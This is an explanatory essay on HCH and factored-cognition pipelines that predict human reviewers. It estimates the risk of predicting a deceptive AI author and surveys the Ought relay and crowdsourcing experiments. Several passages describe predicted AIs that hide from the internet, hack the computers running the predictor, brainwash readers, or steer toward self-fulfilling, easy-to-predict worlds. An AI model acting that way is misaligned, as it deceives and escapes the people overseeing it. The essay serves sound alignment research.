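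The post also considers getting one part from the predictor and doing the other for real. This is strictly worse than requesting both together, because the real attempt might fail. The disadvantage disappears if the part done for real can't fail, which helps a fixed program whose merge step is a few lines of code that count how many criteria a trial meets.

### Why parallel runs are allowed

Hubinger and colleagues use similar reasoning to rule out most factored cognition. A superintelligent AI could fake anything, so the hypothesis that one faked the whole page is about equally probable whatever the page contains. The hypothesis that people wrote it gets less probable with each unlikely result on the page. Feeding one run's output into the next therefore raises the chance of predicting an AI author, whereas a fresh run on its own page returns that chance to its starting level.

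They add that the compounding has a limit, because the predictor will eventually attribute the notes, correctly, to a predictive model. This is little reassurance, since nothing guarantees that the most likely such model is aligned. For a routine review, the predictor seems much more likely to attribute the notes to a predictive model than to a hidden superintelligence, given how well leading models recognised AI text in tests by Desai and colleagues.

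Running steps in parallel also has a limit. If each step has an independent probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, the designer should expect to encounter one after about 1 / p steps. At 3.3 in a million, that is about 300,000 steps, or 60,000 runs of the five-step program or 12,000 full runs of the 25-step tree. The number of steps grows quickly with depth. With three questions per person and a depth limit of d, a full run of the example tree takes 3ᵈ⁺¹ − 2 steps. A limit of 10 gives 177,145 steps and a limit of 11 gives 531,439, so a single question could take more than 300,000 steps. This calculation treats every step in the tree as isolated, so it understates the tree's risk.

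Correlated risks are an exception. If the designer thinks there is a 1% chance that deceptive AIs wrote this kind of page, but the predictor already has information that settles whether they did, then either every run is bad or none is. The risk stays at 1% for one run or a million. If each run instead had an independent 1% risk, a hundred runs would have a 63% chance of including a bad one.

How correlated the runs are depends on whether the uncertainty is the predictor's or people's. james.lucassen and evhub argue that the predictor is probably much less uncertain about the world than people are about what it believes, so its answers should tend to agree across runs. They add that a manipulative AI could make the runs more independent by hiding from the internet, which would leave the predictor less sure whether the AI exists.

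Correlation also defeats a safeguard that Hubinger and colleagues mention, which is to run the same request several times and take the majority answer. If three independent runs each have a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least two are bad is about 0.03%. If the runs are perfectly correlated, it is still 1%, and all three bad answers may agree. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that voting only works if a single bad output does no damage before the vote, and a predicted AI might, for example, try to hack the computers that the predictor runs on. Voting also suits questions with one right answer, such as the number of dropouts, better than the choice of what to ask next.

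### Asking again and consulting a copy

An earlier answer can influence a later request without appearing in it. Suppose a designer learns from one answer that the researchers registered hospital admissions as the main outcome, and then sends a new reviewer the report and the registry entry with the question "Do these two documents name the same main outcome?" The earlier answer prompted the question, but the page is as ordinary as it would be if no model had answered anything. This is sequential questioning, and it seems acceptable because no page contains research with no apparent source.

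Recursive consultation, in which the predicted people use the predictor themselves, is more dangerous because the predictor has to forecast a world that contains its own output. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices. If investors act on its forecasts, a predicted fall can cause a sell-off that makes the forecast correct. A predictor that takes such effects into account may favor answers that make the world easier to predict, whether or not anyone benefits.

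They find the problem especially pronounced when a pipeline feeds outputs back in series, because a more agentic model might choose early answers that make the later ones easier. In the drug trial, an early answer of "the report gives too little information to judge" would make the merge step easier, because the person there would have very little left to say.

Christiano's HCH is recursive by definition. In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post about predicting worlds in which people had solved alignment, one reader proposed running HCH instead. With reasoning close to the odds rule, the reader argued that improbable worlds are likely to contain a deceptive AI, so a designer should request only fairly probable ones. The reply was that a world able to run HCH probably hasn't restricted access to powerful chips, so somebody else's unsafe AI has likely taken it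 over.

The reply is a good objection to a page that describes HCH. It is a weaker objection to code that runs an HCH-style tree while each page describes an office, because the world on the page then need not contain a predictor, and the page no longer requires the model to forecast people who are consulting a machine. The tree is still recursive in the designer's code, though, and the model may well detect that it wrote the notes.

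Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar line, if less explicitly. They rule out feeding a year of research back into the predictor, but they accept step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out its working and continues from it. They even think a competitive predictor will need it, provided that the reasoner it predicts is human. Both methods feed the model's output back to it, but step-by-step reasoning produces a normal document, in which half a page of someone's working is followed by the other half.

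### What the two arrangements put on the page

Predicted humans in a tree see earlier answers by design. In a full run of the 25-step example, 12 pages include at least one answer from another step, while only the merge page does in the five-step program.

No page in the example tree has more than three answers on it, however deep the tree goes. But near the top of a deep tree, a single answer may contain the work of hundreds of predicted people, even though the page presents it as a note that one colleague wrote this morning. If the note reads like an ordinary colleague's, x stays high. If it is as good as the designer hoped, the page has to explain its quality, and the true explanation is the machine on Hugh's desk.

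A fixed program avoids this problem only if its merge step also avoids it. Code can merge the answers if they are numbers or yes/no. Otherwise the merge page has to be believable on its own, for example as four completed forms with a blank box for the overall judgement. Reviewers normally see pages like that, so its x might be close to that of the separate questions.

Fixing the questions in advance does not guarantee such pages. A designer could write a ten-stage program in which each predicted researcher receives everything the previous ones produced overnight, and the odds at the last stage would be the 0.17 from before. A tree whose people pass each other one-line answers to everyday questions would be far safer. The page's contents therefore matter more than who chose the split.

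Who splits the task still affects how well anyone can control the pages, because the least believable page dominates the total risk, and only the designer of a fixed program can be sure of seeing that page before the run. For example, in a run of 25 steps with the same prior, 24 pages might have x = 0.9 and one might have x = 1 in 10,000. The 24 pages together add about 2.7 in 100,000 to the odds of an AI author, while the least believable page adds 1 in 100, which is more than 99% of the risk.

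## What can each arrangement compute, and does it always give one answer?

A pipeline can have believable pages and a low risk of predicting an AI author, and still not have a definite answer. Unlimited HCH has this problem. Write M(q) for the machine's answer to a question q, and H(q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to q when he can use the machine M. Christiano's definition then requires, for every question,

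M(q) = H(q, M).

The machine appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation can be used to check a proposed machine but doesn't show how to build one. A machine that satisfies the equation is called a fixed point, because copying the answers of a Hugh who uses it gives back the same machine.

### When Hugh passes the question on

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether the drug trial shows that the drug works, and he types the question into the machine and repeats its answer. H(q, M) is then just M(q), so the equation becomes M(q) = M(q). Any answer satisfies it, including "yes", "no" and text unrelated to the question.

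If Hugh is contrary and always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, neither "yes" nor "no" is consistent. If the machine can answer at random, saying "yes" with probability p, the equation becomes p = 1 − p, whose only solution is p = 1/2. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* applies random answers more generally, to programs that query an oracle about one another. It argues that if running times and question lengths are limited, there are only finitely many possible questions and a consistent set of answers exists. *Epistemology of HCH* describes work by Abram Demski that models HCH in much the same way. In these models, random answers ensure at least one solution, but there may still be many.

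In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised the problem of many solutions. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Every copy of Hugh would then pass it up the tree, and the equation would hold. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition if the queries aren't well-founded, that is, if a chain of consultations can go on forever. He said that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

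A little independent judgement can remove the ambiguity without making the machine useful. Say Hugh copies the machine nine times in ten and otherwise judges the trial himself, getting it right 80% of the time. The machine's chance of being right then satisfies p = 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.8, whose only solution is p = 0.8. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, had asked what anyone gains if all the copies relay one unaided answer. In this case they gain nothing, because the machine is only as accurate as Hugh alone.

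### One answer when the questions get smaller

Kennaway also suggested fixing this by having Hugh consult the machine only about questions "smaller" than the one he received. To see why this works, suppose every question has a size, a whole number from 0 upwards, and Hugh asks only about questions of smaller size. Let M and M′ be two machines that both satisfy the equation.

- For a question of size 0 there is nothing smaller to ask. Hugh answers alone, so M and M′ give the same answer.
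- Now suppose M and M′ agree on every question of size less than n, and take a question q of size n. Hugh consults the machine only about smaller questions, where M and M′ agree. He therefore sees the same notes with either machine and gives the same answer, so M(q) = M′(q).

By induction, M and M′ agree on every question, so there is only one solution. If Hugh's answers vary, the same proof works with a probability distribution in place of each answer, and gives only one distribution for each question, provided each consultation is a fresh draw from the machine. The proof also shows how to compute the solution, by starting with the questions of size 0 and working upwards.

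A depth limit is a special case in which a question's size is the number of levels left. "Does the drug work?" with two levels left counts as a different question from the same words with one level left. With this limit, even the Hugh who passes everything on has a definite answer, because the copy at the bottom has no machine and must decide alone.

That answer may depend heavily on the limit. If the contrary Hugh would say "yes" unaided, he says "no" with one level below him, "yes" with two and "no" with three. Each limit gives one answer, but the answers keep alternating as the limit grows, so "HCH with unlimited depth" is still undefined for him. Rafael Harth, also commenting on Christiano's post, proposed starting from a prediction of the unaided person and defining HCHᴾ as what a series of training rounds approaches. Harth noted that nobody could complete the infinitely many rounds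 this requires.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a budget that limits the total number of calls rather than their depth. Each person decides how much of the remaining budget a subquestion may use, and gets back whatever the subquestion doesn't use. Like a depth limit, a budget that shrinks with every call gives a single distribution of answers, but it also prevents the explosion in steps that a depth limit allows.

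Leaving the matter to Hugh's judgment is riskier because real questions don't have sizes. He might ask whether the change of main outcome matters, the next person might ask whether the researchers had a good reason for it, and a third might ask whether a good reason would stop the change from mattering, which is nearly the first question again. The commenter Vaniver suggested passing along the whole list of questions so far, so that people can notice when they start to repeat. This could work, but it puts more model-written text on every page, and a counter in the code is simpler.

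A designer's program also needs a bound. The five-step program has one, because it works through a list of four questions and stops. But a designer might write a program in which a predicted author keeps revising a draft review until a predicted editor has no objections, which could run for ever. A program that begins by calling itself on the same file never reaches a predicted human. Limiting the number of rounds fixes both problems, and the designer can check the limit before the run.

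### What a predictor might do with a loop

When the code has a bound, it runs one step at a time and each answer is final before the next page uses it, so the code never has to choose among several consistent answers. The predictor may still have to if it accounts for how its output affects the world it is predicting, as in the share-price example.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on historical data does not determine what a model will do when its predictions can influence the data it is predicting. The model's predictions never influenced the historical data, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for considering such influence.

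The model might follow the recursion for a few levels and then guess what predictors usually output. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, though nobody would know where the guess came from. They worry more about a model that looks for a self-consistent answer, because it would favour worlds that are easy to predict, and dead people are easier to predict than live ones. Refusing to act on forecasts that look bad wouldn't solve the problem, since it would favour forecasts that look good to people and are easy to fulfil.

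In the drug trial, a self-fulfilling answer could be as ordinary as "the evidence is inconclusive". A predictor that predicts everyone will repeat this from a colleague's note could be right, whatever the trial found. cousin_it's universal answer is also self-fulfilling, but it relies on brainwashing.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss one remedy, in which people commit to ignoring the prediction if a random number comes out a certain way, and the model then predicts the world in which it did. But other predictors in that world could still respond to what they expect the model to output. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the conditional probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI at all, which is stricter than a world with no malign AI.

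### Training on the pipeline's answers

Running a large tree for every question takes a lot of computation, so developers may want to compress it into one model. In imitative amplification, they train a model to imitate a person who consults that model, then repeat the process with the improved model. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) shows that perfect training would end with a model that satisfies M(q) = H(q, M), the equation for HCH.

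Training the model on its own outputs brings the loop back even if the pipeline's code has none. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such training makes a model more likely to predict itself, and so to settle on a self-fulfilling answer.

They also offer a counterargument. If the model does start predicting what amplification will eventually produce, that should be no worse than running amplification to the end, because the developers were going to get that result anyway. Ideally, training just finishes sooner.

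The argument fails if the model predicts anything else, such as a malign superintelligence pretending to take part in the process. If that happens in one round, it can corrupt every later round, because predicting the final result then includes predicting the superintelligence's contribution. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that early models can change the result they are predicting.

A small example shows how much the early models can matter. Suppose Hugh never reads the trial report. He asks the machine three times whether the drug works and goes with the majority. If the machine says "yes" with probability p, Hugh says "yes" with probability

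p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

This equals p when p is 0, 1/2 or 1, so there are three fixed points. Suppose we repeatedly train the machine to copy Hugh. If the first model outputs "yes" 60% of the time, the model after five rounds of training does so 97% of the time. If the first model outputs it 40% of the time, that falls to 3% after five rounds. The process amplifies the first model's leaning, and nothing in the trial report affects it.

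The first model loses this influence if subquestions always get smaller. If each round of training copies Hugh exactly, then after one round the model gives the right fixed-point answer to every question of size 0, whatever its earlier answers were, because Hugh answers those questions alone. After two rounds it does so for size 1, and after n + 1 rounds for size n. Hubinger and colleagues also expect only one fixed point in the limit if every subquestion is a strict reduction of the original. But they doubt that people can always produce such reductions, and real training stops at a finite depth. A fixed program can guarantee strict reductions, which makes it a safer source of training data in this respect, although the model would still be learning from AI-written text.

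### PSPACE and the limited human

If a pipeline gives a definite answer, we can ask how hard a problem it can solve. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n². It is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial, however long the calculation takes.

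A very long calculation can run in a little memory, because it can reuse that memory. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. A computer can test the numbers one by one and keep only the running total. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ numbers to test, but the total never needs more than 100 binary digits.

They use these classes to estimate what people could supervise. Their method is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human decides who wins. They replace the human with an algorithm that can only solve problems in P, and prove that perfect debaters could lead this limited judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. They add that PSPACE can be described equivalently as the problems solved by games of polynomial length, which resemble debates, or by recursion of polynomial depth, which resembles amplification.

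A tree of limited humans with polynomial depth can't compute more than a computer with polynomial memory can. The computer can work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only the pages on the path from the top to the current person. If the number of levels and the length of each page are both polynomial, so is the memory it needs.

### A formula with 20 variables

The tree can also solve every problem in PSPACE, because each one translates into the question of whether a formula that uses "for every" and "there exists" over true-or-false variables is true. For example, "for every x there exists a y that differs from x" is true, because y can be chosen after x is known. The order matters, because "there exists a y that differs from every x" is false.

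Now take 20 variables, with "for every" and "there exists" alternating, followed by a condition on all 20. This program decides whether the whole formula holds:

```
function holds(condition, values):
    k = length(values)
    if k = 20:
        return predict_person("Is this condition true for these values?",
                              condition, values)
    a = holds(condition, values + [false])
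    b = holds(condition, values + [true])
    if k is even:
        return a and b      // "for every"
    return a or b           // "there exists"
```

The designer starts the program with an empty list of values, and it tries both values of the first variable, then both values of the second, and so on. A "for every" variable needs both attempts to succeed, while a "there exists" variable needs only one. After 20 levels, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values to check. Each check is trivial, and no page contains an answer from another step.

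HCH solves the formula the same way if Hugh knows the method. Each Hugh asks the same question twice, once for each value of the next variable, and combines the answers with "and" or "or". With two questions per person and a depth limit of 20, the code for a human-chosen tree would take 4,194,301 steps. About three quarters of those steps do work that the fixed program does in code.

Either way, the number of steps is a problem in practice. With the earlier prior of one in a million and independent risks, even a million ordinary pages would include about one AI author on average. A debate would be far shorter, because the debaters would take turns picking values, one defending the formula and the other attacking it, and the judge would check only the final combination. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to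 read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This requires two strong opponents who each look for the other's mistakes, which a pipeline of predicted reviewers doesn't have.

### Deeper trees and pointers

Hubinger extended the analysis to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. Each person carries out one step of a computer's calculation, writes the computer's whole memory into a new question, and asks HCH to continue. If the memory is polynomial in size, the question is short enough to write down. Each question is one step closer to the end of the calculation, so the final answer is correct by induction.

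His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), extends the result from PSPACE to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The memory may now be too big for any page, so instead of writing it all down, people ask questions such as "What symbol was in cell j after step i?" Each answer depends on the answers to a few similar questions about step i − 1. Even if the calculation has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step number has only 31 digits, so the questions stay short. But the tree may be 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, and if its depth is limited to a polynomial, it can't solve problems beyond PSPACE.

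"Weak HCH" is now the usual name for Christiano's original scheme. In strong HCH, people can also exchange pointers, which are references to text that they don't have to read. Ought's example is sorting a million-element list. Nobody could read the list in a short session, but a person could receive the instruction "sort list #1", look at part of the list, and pass the pointer to someone else. The text behind a pointer can contain more pointers, so a person can work on one small part of an unlimited memory. Hubinger proves that strong HCH can therefore solve every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem that some algorithm always answers in finite time.

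These proofs assume a perfectly trained model, and little can be inferred from them about actual people. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory a problem needs grows with its size, whereas people have fixed limits. For example, one commenter on Hubinger's first post could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is thought to be outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Another commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P in practice, nobody can build the perfect models in the proofs, so safety arguments about them don't apply to the models people can build. Hubinger largely agreed and said developers need guarantees that hold for imperfect models too. Irving and colleagues describe their own results only as analogies.

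In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what the hardest problem was that HCH could solve with ten levels if each person had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that it was roughly equivalent to getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. That tree would contain about 1.1 billion people, who would do three million years of work in one-day pieces. Complexity theory can't show whether the work of getting to general relativity can be divided this way.

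### A program that asks how to split

The proofs also don't show an advantage for human choice, because everything Hugh does in them follows a rule that Hubinger wrote in advance. A designer could put the same rule into code, so a fixed recursive program with the same depth and pointers can solve everything that these proofs show HCH can solve.

If each person can only solve problems in P, the five-question program can't solve problems outside P either, because it uses a fixed number of people. Recursion makes problems beyond P solvable by turning a short program into a huge number of steps.

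A designer can also write a program that contains no method for the problem. It only asks the person how to split the question, sends out the resulting subquestions in the same way, and returns the answers. That program is HCH, or HCH with a depth limit if the designer adds a counter. It works as an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions it receives while running, and here the instructions come from predicted people. It isn't a fixed program in the sense used so far, because it leaves the subquestions open until the run begins.

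Human-chosen decomposition can also imitate a fixed program. Ought suggests that people in a tree with pointers could act as an interpreter for a simple programming language. A designer could therefore give Hugh a fixed program along with the question, and he and his copies could carry it out line by line. Since each arrangement can imitate the other, a theorem about which problems are solvable in principle is no reason to prefer either one.

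In practice, somebody has to know the method before they can write a fixed program. In Ought's example of a recursive question, a person splits 351 × 5,019 into 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019. The same method works for every multiplication, so a designer can write it down once and never ask a predicted human how to split the problem.

The steps for proving a mathematical conjecture are harder to fix in advance, because the useful lemmas depend on the conjecture. In Vaniver's example, Hugh looks at the conjecture, thinks he could prove it with lemmas A, B and C, and asks for those. A designer who could list them in advance would already have done much of the proof. A fixed program could still succeed in principle by generating every possible proof of up to 1,000 characters and having a person check each one. With 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of exactly 1,000 characters.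 Letting Hugh choose the lemmas doesn't make more problems solvable in principle, but it might make the search small enough to run.

It only does so if Hugh can think of useful lemmas. Irving and colleagues point out that ordinary amplification depends on whether people can ask good enough subquestions, and suggest training a model to find revealing questions instead. A pipeline that predicts only people can't use such a model.

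## What happened when real people chose the splits, and when designers chose them?

Experiments with real people can test whether people think of useful subquestions and whether they can work on one piece of a problem without seeing the rest. They are also the closest evidence on how a pipeline of predicted humans would perform, because an accurate predictor reproduces people's mistakes as well as their successes. For example, an accurate prediction of what a programmer would write after ten minutes of debugging won't identify a bug that the programmer couldn't find in that time.

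### Programming in relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which Ought had 103 volunteer programmers solve maths puzzles in relay from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematical insight and a working program. One example is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code. The next player, new to the problem, continued from those notes and code for another ten minutes, and so on until somebody got the answer. Nobody divided the work in advance, so each player decided what to do and what to leave for the next.

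The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Together they spent 48 hours, an average of about seven turns, or 72 minutes, per puzzle. But only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people, so some attempts stopped before a lone programmer would have finished either. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, and note that they made no rigorous comparison.

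The longest chain of 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code handled the first digit of each number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes, which was too short to understand the program well enough to find it. On another puzzle, 13 attempts brought the answer to within a hundred-millionth of the correct one, but the puzzle still counted as unsolved.

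One player later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job. For a puzzle about prime numbers, somebody had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that without understanding the rest. Counting dropouts in a drug trial is similarly self-contained, but a person would think to ask whether the researchers switched the main outcome only after understanding a good part of the trial.

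Another player's harsher account, available only second-hand, was that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Splitting the task contributed nothing to successes like that. But not every success happened this way, since Goldhaber and Evans trace one correct answer through three attempts that built on each other.

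Two differences from a human-chosen tree probably made the relay harder. In the tree, Hugh can send out a question and read the answer before deciding what to do next, whereas a relay player hands everything over and never sees it again. The relay player also inherits all the earlier notes. A page in the example tree has only the question, the file and at most three answers, so nobody would have faced a ten-page document.

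It is less clear that a tree would have found the bug, because someone would have had to ask about that line, and people rarely ask about a line they don't already suspect. A designer's program could have routinely sent out every line for checking, although a checker who sees only one line needs to know what it is for. In 2019 Ought moved on to tree-structured tasks, using software called Mosaic that shows each user a single subtask. Goldhaber and Evans say their relay results will be less relevant if the tree structure turns out to be important.

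### Paying strangers to write about New York

A team at Carnegie Mellon University produced short articles about New York City using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks, typically for a few cents each. The team's code fixed the stages as outline, facts and paragraphs, but a worker chose the section headings and so decided what the article would cover. Other workers then supplied one fact each for a heading, and others turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. The code then joined the paragraphs.

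The team made five articles this way. Each took 36 tasks and cost $3.26 on average. The team also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. New workers rated the group articles 4.01 out of 5 on average, the solo articles 3.75, and the city's Simple English Wikipedia entry 3.95. The difference between the group and solo ratings is based on 13 articles and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

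Even if the difference is real, it may have more to do with effort than with thinking. The solo articles averaged 393 words and the group ones 658, and a person paid three dollars for an entire article has good reason to stop early. In a second task, workers made a chart comparing family cars for $3.70 in total. Two listed the criteria and the models, and others filled in the cells. The team couldn't get anyone to make such a chart alone, even for more than the whole group received. Predicted humans don't need to be paid, so a pipeline wouldn't gain much from spreading tedious work among more of them.

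The worker's choice of headings was a weak point. In one of the five articles, a bad outline damaged everything that came after it, so the team tested outlines separately. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty more each received three of those outlines and built a new one from their parts, adding nothing of their own. When other workers compared an original outline with a merged one, they chose the merged one 61% of the time. Seven of the original outlines won at most 35% of their comparisons, and no merged outline won less than 35%.

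This is the most direct evidence here on how well people split tasks, at least for the easy task of outlining an article. About a third of the people who divided the task alone did it noticeably badly. A tree's designer could copy the remedy by asking three predicted humans how to split each question and a fourth to combine their suggestions. Each split would then take four steps instead of one, and the fourth human's page would contain model-written text.

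### When the designers planned almost everything

The same team also tried to turn a paper from the journal *Science* into a news story. The paper was about how social influence affects which songs become popular. Two professional journalists helped the team identify the parts of a typical science story, and the team designed a procedure for each part. The program had 31 subtasks, used 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100.

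The first version of the program failed because it gave workers the paper and asked for the most important thing a general reader should know, which was too hard for them. After several revisions, the team gave workers only the paper's abstract, along with an example of an abstract and the opening of the news story written from it. Four people, including a journalist and the paper's first author, rated the results out of 7. The openings scored between 1.25 and 6.25, and the descriptions of the research between 1.8 and 4.4.

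None of the openings or descriptions mentioned the important finding that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed it too. The journalist thought the two professions might care about different things. If so, the program worked as its designers intended and produced what a news reader would want. A designer who wanted the finding about prediction included would have had to know about it and ask for it.

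Like Reppert and colleagues, the team had to revise its program after seeing it fail. A designer probably rarely gets the questions right the first time. The team could see real workers fail and change the instructions before the next attempt. In a human-chosen tree, subquestions serve as the instructions, and somebody writes each one once, during the run, for a single reader.

### One step of an argument at a time

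Ought (2020) tested a stricter kind of isolation in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

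At least four judges assessed each step, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments. The best results for each kind of argument, among settings that kept precision above 80%, were:

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

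Rejecting every claim would have been about 51% accurate, so the isolated judges learned something from the arguments. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on those rules. In the last row, a step passed if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it more than a 23% chance. If the median judge has to give it more than 75%, accuracy falls to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not show that arguments with subclaims did significantly better than quotations alone.

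The rule that every step must pass explains part of the caution. If a sound step passes 80% of the time and errors are independent, a sound argument passes 41% of the time with four steps (0.8⁴) and 0.4% of the time with 25. The four-step figure is close to the share of true claims that passed in the experiment, where arguments averaged 4.2 steps. Longer false arguments are also easier to catch, because one rejected step is enough. A designer who wants to use this rule in a big fixed program needs very reliable steps, or several predicted judges at each step, so that sound arguments still pass.

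Under one of the looser rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

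Another argument used the words "rich kids" and "brats" to support the claim that a film was about high-school activists. The review made clear in various places that the characters were older, but no short quotation could show this. The evidence was spread across a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and each side could quote only 200 characters per step.

The person who merges the answers in the drug-trial program has the same difficulty, because they can't tell from the four answers that an outcome was switched. Showing them the file would help, but it would also reduce the isolation that the experiment was meant to test.

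Ought's experiment resembles a fixed program in that an expert set every step before any judge saw one. But the expert had already read the whole review and knew whether the claim was true, while an ordinary designer has to write questions for files that nobody has read yet. The experiment therefore tests whether people can check a split made by an informed person, but not whether anyone could make a good split without that information. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the research and picked claims that suited two-level arguments, so other claims might be harder.

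### When the plan has to change

Designers who fix the division of labour assume that they can see the whole job in advance. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied how fixed workflows constrain complex work by crowds. According to 1Cademy's *Implications for Future Design*, a set of readers' notes on the research, the main conclusion is that workflows are limited tools when goals evolve unpredictably and people have to adapt as they go. The researchers also found that the structure workflows impose still matters, and recommend that future systems balance it with flexibility.

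This problem can arise even though the user's question normally stays the same throughout a pipeline's run, because reading the file can change the work needed to answer it. Once someone notices the switched outcome in the drug trial, the date of the switch matters more than the number of dropouts, but the fixed program will still send its remaining questions in the original order.

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers on dividing work among crowds and language models. In these papers, designers who wanted more creative results let users guide the process, collected varied responses and made the structure adaptable. These methods are not especially useful for counting dropouts, where variety is error. Letting workers change the plan makes more sense for open-ended jobs, though it is also hardest to tell in those jobs whether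 a change improved the plan.

### Does insight survive being divided?

Some critics of factored cognition found the relay results entirely predictable from their experience of working in companies. One described engineering projects in which ten people could design a better device than any of them could alone, because they constantly explained things to each other until they all had much the same understanding of the whole job. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and only someone who knew about both could see that. The critic thought the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

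The same critic compared ordinary thinking to a meeting. Most of what the participants know is irrelevant at any moment, so they stay quiet until someone says something that reminds them of a relevant fact. When one person suggests an idea, for instance, a colleague may say that they tried it last week and it failed. In factored cognition, each participant arrives, gives a report and leaves. For example, the reader who counts dropouts might know that this company has switched outcomes before, but wouldn't think to mention it until the subject came up, and would have left by then.

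The AI researcher Rohin Shah described a further difficulty in a podcast quoted in *Intuition*, a forum post about factored cognition. The mathematician Ramanujan could look at a very hard problem and feel that the answer should be a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and had the solution. He could have passed hardly any of this process to a colleague.

*Intuition* generalises the point to all kinds of thinking. People catch a ball without knowing how they work out where it will land. Similarly, a chess master sees that a position is promising, and a mathematician has results ready that others would need to calculate. The post calls such abilities "primitives", because a person can't inspect them or divide them further. People acquire them through talent and experience, sometimes thousands of hours of it. HCH can start with an expert who already has many primitives, and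 may add some along the way, but no one in the tree works for long enough to develop an expert's set from scratch.

If this is right, neither a fixed program nor Hugh can use an ability that the predicted person lacks. It also suggests choosing a person whose experience suits the task. An experienced trial statistician may compare outcomes with the registry out of habit, so a tree of statisticians could find the switch where a tree of general reviewers would not.

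Critics accept that some work divides well, as assembly lines and markets for interchangeable products show. They object that making advanced AI safe by splitting tasks requires nearly every problem to divide, because a single piece that people can't split could spoil the result. A pipeline that only reviews drug trials needs far fewer problems to divide. Reviewers already work through trials with standard forms, so a large part of that job evidently does divide, and the dispute is about what the forms leave out.

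### What small trials leave out

Defenders of factored cognition also had low expectations of the relay. Before anyone had played, one of them predicted that a puzzle that might take a single programmer five hours would take a relay more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players, if the relay solved it at all. This defender was more hopeful about 45-minute puzzles, but thought that even then the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes and simply work out the answer, much as the second-hand account describes. The defender would have been more optimistic if each turn had lasted half an hour.

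Such forecasts make the failure less damaging to the theory but also make the theory harder to test. If its supporters expect small groups of people to fail at hard problems whether or not the theory is true, failures in trials of this size are only weak evidence against it. Ought may have chosen its tests because it was looking for successes that would support a safety argument and accepted that failures would prove little.

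Defenders' first objection is that the trials were too small. If each person asks two subquestions and the tree has 100 levels, it contains about 2¹⁰⁰ people and may be able to use methods that no real organisation could. Critics reply that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes. The argument from size is weak for a pipeline of predicted humans anyway, because the designer has to run every step, and each step adds to the risk that the model will predict an AI author. Only a developer who trains a model to imitate the tree can hope to benefit from 2¹⁰⁰ people, and that requires training on AI-written text.

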